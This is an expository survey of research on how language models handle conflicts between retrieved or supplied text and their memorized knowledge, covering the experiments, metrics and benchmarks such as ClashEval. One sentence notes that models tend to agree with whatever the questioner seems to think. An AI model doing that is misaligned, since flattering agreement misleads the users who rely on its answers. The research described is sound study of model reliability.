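# How language models resolve conflicts between supplied context and parametric knowledge

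## How a conflict between context and parametric knowledge is set up and measured

A large language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) until the reply is complete. Developers train it on vast amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Training also stores facts in the weights, so a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will very probably continue with "Budapest". Researchers call what a model has learned this way its parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights), or its memory.

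Parametric knowledge ends at the training cutoff, the date of the latest training text, so the weights contain no information about later events. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* that the first stage of training alone takes months, and facts can go stale in that time.

The other source of an answer is the context, meaning all the text a model receives at the time of use. Chatbot users see only part of it. The company that runs the service usually puts a system prompt before the user's first message, with instructions on tone or forbidden subjects and sometimes facts such as today's date. The user's messages and the model's own earlier replies follow. Many services also use software that searches the web or a private archive for relevant passages and adds them to the context.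 Results from other tools, such as a database, are added the same way. None of this changes the model's weights, so a correction that a user types in one conversation is missing from the next unless something puts it back into the context.

### How the two sources come apart

A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, trace such conflicts to two main causes, one of which is that the model's knowledge is out of date. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a passage that names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, while the model still has Andy Jassy in the post. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an example from men's football, where Argentina were world champions from 2022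 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match has the old champion in its weights. Retrieval is the usual remedy for outdated knowledge, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any retrieved passage that corrects the model also conflicts with its parametric knowledge.

The other cause is false text in the context. A web page may contain an honest mistake, or someone may have planted false text there for a search system to find. Users say things that are wrong, and an operator can write a false claim into a system prompt, by accident or on purpose. Memory can be wrong too, because the training text includes unreliable pages. Researchers also create conflicts to study the other kinds.

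How common these conflicts are outside the laboratory depends on what one counts. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group found them rare in passages returned by real searches, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. Kortukov and colleagues instead paired each question with a genuine document that held the correct answer. The model's unaided answer conflicted with the document on 14% to 82% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. These percentages measure how often models of that generation were wrong about something a good document could have corrected, not how often search engines return conflicting passages.

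A conflict between context and memory differs from an inter-context conflict, in which passages within the context disagree with each other, regardless of what the model remembers. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 inter-context conflicts and found that they consistently favoured the evidence that came earlier. An experimenter who supplies several passages at once therefore risks mistaking an effect of passage order for an effect of memory.

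An intra-memory conflict is entirely within the model's weights. The training text contained contradictory statements, and the model answers the same question differently as the wording changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that extra text in the prompt gives some control over a context-memory conflict, while an intra-memory conflict originates in the training data. The distinction matters for any test of context against memory, because a model that names different producers of a film depending on how the question is worded has no settled memory for a passage to contradict.

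### The test, step by step

Most experiments share a basic design, which *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts in code generation, puts in notation. Researchers split each prompt into a context c and a query q, and take the model's response to the query alone, M(q), as its parametric knowledge on that query. They then write a context c′ that contradicts M(q) and record the model's response to both c′ and q, M(c′, q).

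A model's closed-book answer is its response to the query alone. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected closed-book answers from eight models on two question sets. One was PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked each model for its answer and a paragraph of supporting background. In their running example, they ask who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and the model answers Demis Hassabis. When a model replied "Unknown", as ChatGPT did on 11% of PopQA, they dropped the question because there was no answer to contradict.

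Researchers differ over which of the remaining answers to keep. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when given the original passage. Xie and colleagues also kept wrong closed-book answers, reasoning that these are stored in the weights too. Kortukov and colleagues kept only the wrong ones, reasoning that retrieval is meant to correct a model's errors. In every case, the list of questions has to be made separately for each model, because models differ in what they have learned.

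The next step is to check that the closed-book answer is stable. Xie and colleagues gave each model its own background paragraph as evidence and asked the question again, since a model with a stable memory should repeat its answer. On PopQA, the share of answers that changed ranged from 2.3% for Llama2-70B to 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, and the researchers discarded those questions. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used a stricter test. They counted a fact as part of a model's knowledge only if the model gave the same answer to every paraphrase of the question and also rejected the contrary answer. They avoided relying on a single yes-or-no question because models tend to agree with whatever the person asking seems to think.

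The third step is to create counter-evidence, which is text written or edited to contradict the closed-book answer. The simplest version is one sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Longpre and colleagues replaced the name in a genuine passage. Xie and colleagues changed the answer (for example, from Hassabis to Jeff Dean), had ChatGPT write a fluent paragraph supporting the new answer, and used a second program to confirm that it did. Early studies disagreed about whether models keep their memorized answer or adopt the one in the context, partly because they created the false text in these different ways.

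The experimenter then asks the question again with the counter-evidence in the context, and sorts the replies by whether they give the passage's answer, the closed-book answer, a third answer, or no answer. Free-form replies are hard to sort because one reply may mention both the passage's answer and the closed-book answer, so Xie and colleagues had the model choose between those two and "Uncertain". Fouilhé and colleagues searched the first ten tokens of each reply for either answer, and as a cross-check compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two.

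Sorting replies by answer doesn't show whether they mention the disagreement, which matters to users. Mentioning it is called flagging, and it has to be measured separately because a reply can follow the passage and still flag the conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) counted flags over prompts that all contained a conflict, and only about a third of responses flagged it. Gemini and two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) flagged the conflict much more often in their reasoning, the text produced before an answer, than in the explanation written for the user. The most common pattern was what the study calls silent adoption, in which the model registers no conflict and follows the document. For every model, flagging was associated with keeping the memory answer, but this doesn't show that noticing a conflict makes a model resist the document, since a firmer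 memory could account for both.

### Two measures and what they miss

The context-following rate is the share of all conflict cases in which the model gives the answer stated in the context. The memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, leaves out the replies that match neither source. If p_o is the share of replies with the original (memory) answer and p_s the share with the substitute (context) answer, then

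M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Suppose a model is tested on 150 facts it knows, each with a passage that contradicts it. In 90 replies the model follows the passage, in 45 it gives its memorized answer, and in 15 it does neither. The context-following rate is 90/150, or 60%. The memorization ratio is 45/(45 + 90), or 33%. The two do not add up to 100% because the first counts all 150 replies and the second leaves out the 15 that did neither. Either measure can mislead on its own. The context-following rate does not show how many of the other replies gave the memorized answer, and the memorization ratio does not show how many replies did neither.

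| Invented test | Follows passage | Keeps memory | Neither | Context-following rate | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 known facts | 90 | 45 | 15 | 60% | 33% |
| 150 known facts, more stray replies | 60 | 30 | 60 | 40% | 33% |
| 150 known facts and 50 unknown ones | 140 | 45 | 15 | 70% | 24% |

In the second row, the counter-evidence disrupts the model's answers on 60 questions, but the memorization ratio stays the same. The third row omits the closed-book step and so includes 50 facts that the model never learned. The model repeats the passage on all 50 because it has no memorized answer to give, which makes it look more likely to follow context than it is. Fouilhé and colleagues found this problem when they tested 31 models. On questions about who wrote a book, several small models almost never kept a memorized answer under conflict, because they could not name a single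 author even in a test without conflict.

Replies that flag the conflict can also be counted. If 50 of the 150 replies in the first row flag it, and 10 of those are among the 90 that follow the passage, then 80 of the 150 replies (53%) follow the passage without flagging the conflict.

Both measures also wait for an answer to flip before they register anything. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, objected that a single number for a whole model hides which passages carry weight and which facts are easy to dislodge. Their alternative, the persuasion score, compares the model's probabilities over possible answers with and without the passage:

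persuasion = Σ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers a. Suppose a model without any passage puts 90% on Warsaw and 10% on London, and the sentence about London moves it to 60% and 40%. It still answers Warsaw, so the memorization ratio shows no effect. The persuasion score is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), about 0.31, where zero would mean no change. Averaging the score over many passages gives a susceptibility score for the fact. In a close study of one model, Du and colleagues found lower susceptibility for people and places that appear more often in training text. The method needs the model's probabilities, which the companies behind commercial chatbots do not always release.

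Results depend on the wording of the test, whichever formula is used to measure them. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the model and the conflict fixed and changed only the phrasing of the question, for example from a plain question to a sentence opening "Of course, the capital of...". In one model, Qwen3-14B, the share of answers from memory moved by 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80). They also inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this padding, the context-following rate of an older model, Pythia-2.8B, rose from 29% to 93%, while similar padding lowered the rate in the Ministral-3 family by as much as 39 points. Results also depend on how the model's remembered answer is presented. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), DeepSeek followed a contradicting document 80% of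 the time when a single message told it what it had "previously stated", and 53% when the test ran over several turns. Each percentage therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and comparisons between studies that used different prompts are suspect.

### Why neither source should always win

A high context-following rate can be good or bad, depending on whether the context is correct. A model that always defers to the supplied text will name the current head of Amazon Web Services and the current world champions if the text is up to date, but it will also repeat false claims. For example, one passage in the test material of Sun and colleagues recommends motor oil for a toothache and sandpaper for the decayed part of the tooth. A model that always trusts its memory does better on the toothache question but keeps naming Argentina as world champions after another team has won the title.

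Sun and colleagues showed that the same model can rely too much on memory in one task and too much on context in another. They gave GPT-5.2 passages that agreed or disagreed with its memory and varied the task. When the model was told to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for passages with an implausible contradiction than for passages that agreed with its memory, so it was still drawing on memory. When it was told to answer from its own knowledge, with the passage as a distraction, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

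The best response to a conflict depends on how trustworthy the source is and what the user asked for. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has the model attach a confidence to each fact it states from memory, keeps both sources in the answer, and makes the degree of trust in the context an explicit setting. Flagging the conflict is an informal version of the same idea. It suits many cases in which neither the model nor the operator can tell which side is out of date, but it is pointless in others, such as when a user asks for a sentence to be copied from a novel and doesn't need a note that the events are invented.

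That last case also shows that the counts are weak evidence of what a model takes to be true. In another example from Sun and colleagues, a passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party held by a witch among tiny aliens. The task is to extract the passage's explanation, so the correct response is the dance party. A model that gives this response has followed the context perfectly, but hardly anyone would infer that it believes in the party. The inference is harder to dismiss when the false claim is plausible, comes from the system prompt and shapes a long conversation. Whether following a text ever amounts to believing it remains open at this point. Deciding that requires different evidence, such as whether the model reasons from the claim on related questions, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally as it does true statements.

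## Swapped names and fluent false passages: the experiments of 2021 and 2023

Two early experiments gave opposite results on whether a model follows a passage or its own memory when the two conflict. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues changed one name in genuine passages and found that question-answering models often kept the memorized answer. In 2023 Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting an answer that contradicted the model's memory, and the models they tested mostly followed the passages. All of these models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, and later sections cover current models. But researchers still build conflicts in both ways, and the reason the results differed is less settled than Xie and colleagues suggested.

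### Changing the name in a genuine passage

Longpre and colleagues tested then-standard question-answering systems, in which a retriever finds a passage and a reader produces the answer from it. Their main reader was T5, a Google language model, in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to answer a question given a single retrieved passage. They trained some readers on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, and others on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles.

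A program then selected questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with a random answer of the same kind from the same collection. For example, one question asks whom you meet at the gates of heaven. The original passage has Saint Peter guarding the gates, and the altered one has the fashion designer Mary Quant. The researchers graded 80 to 100 passages by hand for each method of choosing a replacement. They judged 84% of swaps of this kind grammatical, against 98% of the untouched passages. A careful reader could usually tell what an altered passage claimed. When the researchers looked for the answer themselves, they settled on the inserted answer in 82% of the swapped passages and found the right answer in 91% of the originals.

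The readers did worse, rarely giving the new name more than half of the time on Natural Questions. They gave the original answer, which no longer appeared in the passage, on up to 20% of questions, and readers trained on NewsQA did so on up to 75%. The memorization ratio was much higher when the answer had appeared in the fine-tuning data. For readers trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers.

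Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, give the shares behind a ratio of 27% in the 2021 work. The reader kept the original answer on 17% of questions and gave the new one on 47%. On the remaining 36% it did neither, although it had answered these questions correctly before the swap. Longpre and colleagues sampled 40 of these other replies and found that nearly half were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage. Asked what "El Pollo Loco" means, with a passage that now gave "Chile" as the translation, one reader replied "the oiled bird". On Natural Questions, the readers followed the passage more often than their memory, and the original answers they kept were mostly ones they had learned in fine-tuning.

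Larger readers were more likely to give the memorized answer instead of the one in the passage. On questions with familiar answers, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of flattening. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that their largest reader was still far smaller than the biggest language models of the day. Their results suggested that those models would rely on memorized answers even more.

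### Writing a passage for the other answer

Xie and colleagues suspected that the editing was the cause. In their example, swapping one name produces a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The monument and the country both point to the old answer, so the sentence contradicts itself as well as what the model learned.

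They therefore had ChatGPT write each passage from scratch. The prompt gave it a claim, asked for short supporting evidence, and allowed it to make things up as long as the text was as realistic as possible. The researchers tested three models with private weights (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2) and five with open weights (Qwen-7B, which has seven billion weights, two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna). Besides PopQA, they used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, such as whether selfies are more dangerous than plague in modern times. For these questions, they had ChatGPT argue for the opposite of the model's answer.

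The researchers removed many questions because the model's memory was not stable or the passages did not support their answers. Of PopQA's 14,267 questions, 9,544 remained for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. The researchers also checked 200 examples by hand and found that the program used to judge whether a passage supported its answer was right on 99% of them.

Some of the resulting passages were true. The researchers gave a model a wrong alternative if its closed-book answer was correct, and the true answer if it was wrong. Before filtering, ChatGPT had been right on 44.6% of PopQA and wrong on 44.4%, so roughly half of its conflicts would have been corrections. One model, for example, credited the film *The Cardinal* to Martin Ransohoff, and the contrary passage named Otto Preminger, the actual producer. A high rate of following these passages therefore includes both cases where a model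 accepted a falsehood and cases where it gave up a mistake.

Another question from the same data, about the capital of the Kingdom of France, shows how the two methods differ. The model answered Paris, and the researchers used Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the contrary answer. The middle row of the table shows the model's own paragraph after a name swap.

| Version | Content in brief | Clues that still point to Paris |
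|---|---|---|
| The model's own paragraph | Paris became the capital because of its central, strategic position; it was a centre of culture and trade, and a royal seat since the Middle Ages | All of it |
| The same paragraph after a name swap | Néma became the capital because of its central, strategic position; it was a centre of culture and trade, and a royal seat since the Middle Ages | The position and the medieval royal history |
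| The paragraph ChatGPT wrote for Néma | The French government's website lists Néma as the capital; the royal palace and the seat of government are there, with many museums and galleries | Only the mention of France |

The swapped paragraph still describes Paris but calls it Néma. The remaining details can raise the probability of Paris while the inserted name raises that of Néma. Replacing only exact matches may leave plainer traces. In the paragraph about *The Cardinal*, a program that replaced "Martin Ransohoff" would miss a later sentence that has only the surname. ChatGPT's paragraph is just as false, but its details agree with each other, and only outside knowledge of France contradicts it.

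Xie and colleagues gave the models both kinds of passage. With swapped names, the models tended to repeat their memorized answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and the larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did so more than the smaller ones. With written passages, they mostly gave the passage's answer. When a model was given two written passages supporting the contrary answer and none supporting its own, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% (Vicuna-7B) to 15.8% (PaLM 2). The prompt asked for the best choice according to the given information "and your knowledge", so it did not tell the models to defer to the text.

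The models changed their answers less readily on StrategyQA, where the same ratio was 2.6% for ChatGPT but 32.1% for Vicuna-33B and 44.9% for Vicuna-7B. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a written passage that contradicted it. In 34 of them, they attributed this to an ambiguous passage, a claim that defied common sense, such as snow being black, or a question that gave away its answer. One such question asked which sport EuroBasket 1953 plays, and the passage argued for cycling.

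### Passages for both answers

Search engines often return pages on both sides of a question, so Xie and colleagues also gave the models passages that supported the memorized answer alongside passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for different numbers of supporting and contradicting passages. The researchers shuffled the passages except when they were studying order.

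| Model | None for memory, two against | One for, one against | Two for, two against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 52.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 58.4% | 62.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 45.9% | 56.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 51.7% | 75.7% |

Most of the rise from the first column to the second comes from the memorized answer now having a passage that supports it. Xie and colleagues described the rise as strong confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks, but the scores in the second column are too close to chance for that reading. A model with no memory, choosing at random between two equally good passages, would score 50%. The eight models average 54%, and ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B score below 50%.

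The evidence that models favor their memorized answers is stronger where there were more passages. With two passages on each side, all eight models gave the memorized answer more than half the time, with an average of 64%. ChatGPT gave its memorized answer 30.0% of the time when one passage in three supported it. If it had only been counting passages, it should have given that answer about 70% of the time when two in three did, but the figure was 86.2%. GPT-4 gave its memorized answer 50.3% of the time with one supporting passage in three and 91.0% with two. Both models were still much more likely to give the memorized answer when most of the passages supported it.

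That extra weight was larger for well-known subjects. PopQA records Wikipedia page views for the subject of each question, and Xie and colleagues grouped the questions by these views. The memorization ratio rose with popularity, reaching about 80% for GPT-4 on the most popular group. Xie and colleagues suggested that models see popular facts more often in training and so remember them more strongly. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding of lower susceptibility for frequently mentioned names.

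The model had written the supporting passage itself, but a further test with ChatGPT makes it less likely that the model preferred the passage for its familiar style. When the researchers cut the supporting passage down to the bare answer, which has almost no style to recognise, and left the contrary passage whole, ChatGPT chose its memorized answer 43.9% of the time, about the same as before (42.7%). When they instead cut the contrary passage down to the bare answer, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%.

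The order of the passages could matter more than any of these factors. Llama 2 7B gave its memorized answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came last. PaLM 2's rate rose from 38.6% to 72.2%. ChatGPT slightly favored whichever passage came first, and order had little effect on GPT-4.

Llama 2 7B also repeated irrelevant text. Given a single irrelevant passage and a list of options that included an answer drawn from it, the model chose that answer 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" in 72.0% of such cases. Llama 2 7B's tendency to follow passages was therefore partly copying, so its low memorization ratios against a contrary passage are weak evidence that it treated the passage as credible.

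Chen and colleagues had already found that memory plays a role when a model is given much more text. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader built on the 770-million-weight T5 that can take in a hundred retrieved passages at once. For a Natural Questions item, about 17 of the hundred contained the answer on average. When the researchers swapped the name in a random half of those, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25%. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the figures were 59% and 15%. Because the passages were evenly divided, the researchers concluded that the model was using memory to break the tie.

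The reader did not weigh all the passages equally, however. Replacing the name in the quarter of answer-bearing passages that the retriever had ranked highest switched the answer on about 30% of questions, while replacing it in a random quarter switched the answer on 8%. When Chen and colleagues altered every answer-bearing passage except the three that the reader attended to most, it still gave the original answer 69% of the time on Natural Questions, even though a large majority of those passages now had the new name.

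### ConflictBank: the same pattern with millions of passages

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, reproduced both main results of 2023 on a far larger scale. From 2.9 million Wikidata facts, they had Llama 3 70B write supporting and contradicting passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news story. After automatic filtering, they had about 7.5 million claim-passage pairs and 553,117 questions. They tested twelve open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and counted only questions that a model could answer correctly both without help and with a supporting passage.

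They separated three kinds of conflict. One of their examples shows the differences, starting from the fact that the actress Anne Hathaway received a Primetime Emmy Award.

- In a misinformation conflict, a news story reports that she has won the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, for a first novel.
- In a temporal conflict, she wins the Hugo in April 2033. The researchers chose future dates so that no model could already know the outcome.
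- In a semantic conflict, a different Anne Hathaway, an American writer, wins it.

When a model saw only a contradicting passage, the memorization ratio was below 50% for every model and every kind of conflict. The ratio generally rose above 50% when the model saw one passage for each answer. The first result closely matches that of Xie and colleagues, and the second agrees with theirs as far as a comparison with a 50% chance baseline can show.

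The ratio was lowest for semantic conflicts. Su and colleagues took this to mean that plausible, closely related contradictions confuse models more than outright errors do. A simpler explanation is that a passage about another Anne Hathaway, or about an award in 2033, doesn't contradict the original fact. Both can be true, and the question ("Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?") doesn't specify which woman or year. The researchers' last experiment supports this. With passages for both answers in the prompt, adding the year or a description of the person to the question lowered Llama 3 70B's memorization ratio from 67.5% to 8.3%. Once the question made clear which passage it was about, the model usually used that passage, as a user would want.

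Unlike in 2021, larger models of the same family kept their memorized answers less often in the test with two passages. With the contradicting passage last, the memorization ratio was 56.4% for Llama 2 7B and 39.0% for Llama 2 70B. Larger models also gave more weight to the later passage, so it is hard to say whether they were more persuadable or only more affected by position. The comparison with 2021 is limited, because the T5 readers were never tested on two opposed passages.

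### Whether coherence explains the gap

Xie and colleagues attributed the difference between the 2021 and 2023 results to coherence. Swapping a name makes a passage inconsistent with itself, so a model can detect the problem and disregard the text, whereas a passage written to support the new answer lacks that inconsistency. The best evidence for this explanation is their own comparison. Given the same answer options, the same models kept their memorized answers when names were swapped but adopted the new answers when passages were written to support them, which differences between generations of models can't explain.

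The two kinds of passage also differed in how they supported their answers. A written passage contains arguments for its answer and often cites an official source, while a swapped one only mentions the answer. In the tests with two passages, ChatGPT tended to choose the longer one. A bare contrary answer was much less persuasive than a full paragraph, even though a bare answer is not incoherent, so detail persuades independently of coherence.

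The swapped and written passages may also have covered different questions. Xie and colleagues describe the swap as replacing the "ground truth" name wherever it appeared in the model's own paragraph, but a paragraph built on a wrong memory would not usually contain that name. If they left out the questions that the models got wrong, the swapped passages tested facts that the models had right, while the written ones also included corrections of facts that they had wrong. It would not be surprising if models gave up wrong answers, perhaps half-remembered, more readily.

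Chen and colleagues' results are harder to fit to this explanation. They used the same kind of random name swap as Longpre and colleagues, but applied it to every passage that contained the answer. With a hundred passages, the memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. Repetition of the new name does not explain these low ratios. A reader trained on fifty passages per question and then given only one, with the name swapped, gave the original answer on 0.3% of Natural Questions items and the new name on 82%. That passage was no more coherent than the ones in the 2021 experiment.

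The difference was in the fine-tuning. When a reader trains with one retrieved passage per question, that passage contains the right answer about half of the time or less, so the reader learns to answer the other questions from memory. With a hundred passages, the answer is there for nearly 90% of questions, and copying usually works. Longpre and colleagues had also found that changing the training passages changed how much readers relied on memory, without making the test passages any more coherent. When they trained readers on less relevant passages, the memorization ratio went up. When they added name-swapped passages to the training set, it fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions, and accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

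The meaning of a passage also seems to have had little effect on these older readers. Chen and colleagues edited sentences to say, for example, that the 1995 Buffalo Bills "did not win" their division. Even when they edited every sentence containing the answer, the reader given a hundred passages still answered 1995, or its equivalent, 71% of the time. In another test, on 448 questions, they swapped in answers that were valid under a different reading of the question, rather than random names. With half the passages changed, the reader kept the original answer on 51% of questions, compared with 52% for random names.

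The plausibility of the substituted answer had a small, uneven effect on these readers. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, their T5 reader kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on. Replacing a person or place with an answer of the wrong type had much less effect.

The two results don't show that models became more likely to follow the supplied passage between 2021 and 2023, because the experiments were too different. The 2021 study used T5, fine-tuned to produce short answers, and compared its free-text replies with the expected strings, so a reply could match neither source, as 36% did in one test. Xie and colleagues mostly tested chatbots with general training in following instructions, and had them choose between the two answers and "Uncertain", so they couldn't give a different answer of their own. The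 studies also meant different things by "memory", which for T5 was mostly what it had learned in fine-tuning and for the chatbots was whatever they could answer without a passage.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* reuses PopQA questions, each paired with a contrary passage from an earlier conflict dataset. Because newer models have different parametric knowledge from earlier ones, it first asks each model every question five times without the passage.

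The same model can appear to favor its parametric knowledge or the supplied context depending on how a researcher makes the false passage, and its fine-tuning can affect the result as much as the passage does. Which experiment is the better guide outside the laboratory depends on the text. An out-of-date web page was correct when it was written, so its details agree with each other, and a competent forger makes sure that the details of a forgery agree too. Both resemble the fluent false passages of 2023 more than the swapped names of 2021. A half-updated page, with a new name at the top and the old biography below it, is closer to a name swap. Researchers have since tested documents from real corpora, whose contradictions nobody arranged in advance.

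## Wrong pages and right pages: how far retrieved text overrides what a model knows

Retrieved text can correct a model's wrong answer or lead it to abandon a right one. A test made only of wrong passages can't show whether a model judges passages well, because a model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore gave models both right and wrong pages for the same questions. Like Longpre and colleagues, Wu, Wu and Zou made the wrong pages by changing the answer in genuine ones, but they changed it by measured amounts. One version of a page might overstate a drug's maximum dose by a fifth, and another by a factor of ten.

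### One value altered by degrees

The researchers collected pages in six domains and had GPT-4o write a question about each page, along with the answer and the excerpt that contained it. They report 1,294 questions in total, though the six sets add up to 1,278.

| Domain | Questions | Source of the pages | Versions of the altered answer | GPT-4o correct without the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians | 10 multiples, from 0.1 to 10 times the value | 57.8% |
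| News | 238 | Associated Press, March 2024 | The same 10 multiples | 8.8% |
| Olympic records | 191 | Wikipedia | The same 10 multiples | 62.8% |
| Dates | 200 | Wikipedia | 10 shifts of up to a century either way | 54.0% |
| Names | 200 | Wikipedia | Slight, significant, comical | 44.5% |
| Places | 200 | Wikipedia | Slight, significant, comical | 57.5% |

For the name Bob Green, the slight change was Rob Greene, the significant one Bilgorn Grevalle and the comical one Blob Lawnface. In the same order, the changes for Miami were Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole and Miameme.

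They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Llama 3 model, and the versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet available in the first half of 2024. They prompted each model to answer the question using the retrieved context, in wording taken from popular software for building retrieval systems, and didn't mention that the page might be wrong.

### How often each side prevailed

The results below cover only the cases in which exactly one side was right, either the page or the model's closed-book answer.

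| Model | Page wrong: follows page | Page wrong: keeps memory | Page wrong: neither | Page right: follows page | Page right: keeps memory | Page right: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
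| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

When its own answer was correct and the retrieved page was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the page's answer 60.8% of the time, about twice as often as Claude Opus. All six models rarely kept a wrong answer when the page was right.

Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the figures in the first column because they are shares of all cases, with right and wrong pages weighted equally. Overall accuracy uses the same weighting, so Claude Opus scored 74.3%, the average of 58.5% and 90.1%. Llama 3 scored 50.0%, the same as a program that copied every page would score.

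The equal weighting matters because real searches don't return a wrong page half of the time, and the researchers warn that their rates don't describe ordinary use. If the page were right in 90 of 100 such disagreements, GPT-4o would answer about 85 correctly at the rates in the table, and the copying program 90. If the page were right in only 60, GPT-4o would get 67 and the copying program 60. The two score the same when about 23% of the pages are wrong, and Claude Opus matches the copying program at about 14%. When fewer pages are wrong than that, a model loses more by mishandling right pages than it gains by resisting wrong ones.

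The gap between the two halves of the table also does not show that the models could recognize a good page, because the model knew the answer when the page was wrong and did not know it when the page was right. A model that could not judge pages, but deferred to them whenever it was unsure, would produce the same gap.

### How far off the page is, and how sure the model was

In all six domains, models tended to follow the page less often the further its value had been changed. The better models followed it less often even when the change was small, and their rate fell faster as the change grew. For the same size of change, Claude Opus followed wrong pages about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

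One of their questions asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The genuine page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page.

| Dose on the page | GPT-4o's answer with the page |
|---|---|
| 3 mg (a tenth) | 20 mg |
| 12 mg (two fifths) | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (genuine) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg (one and a half times) | 45 mg |
| 300 mg (ten times) | 20 mg |

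The model accepted the correction and rejected the tenfold error, but it also accepted 45 mg, an overdose of 50%. It rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its own answer than 45 mg is, so the downward slope is an average that may not hold for a single question. The value on the genuine page can also be wrong. In another example, the reference answer for the Olympic record in the 10,000 metres speed skating is 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h.

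The second curve uses the model's confidence in its closed-book answer, measured by the probability it gave to that answer's tokens. These probabilities were available only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The models followed the page less often when their own answer was more probable. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a rise of 10 percentage points in the answer's probability goes with a drop of 4.5 points in how often the model follows the page. Confidence made more difference for dates than for news, where GPT-4o had known fewer than one answer in ten.

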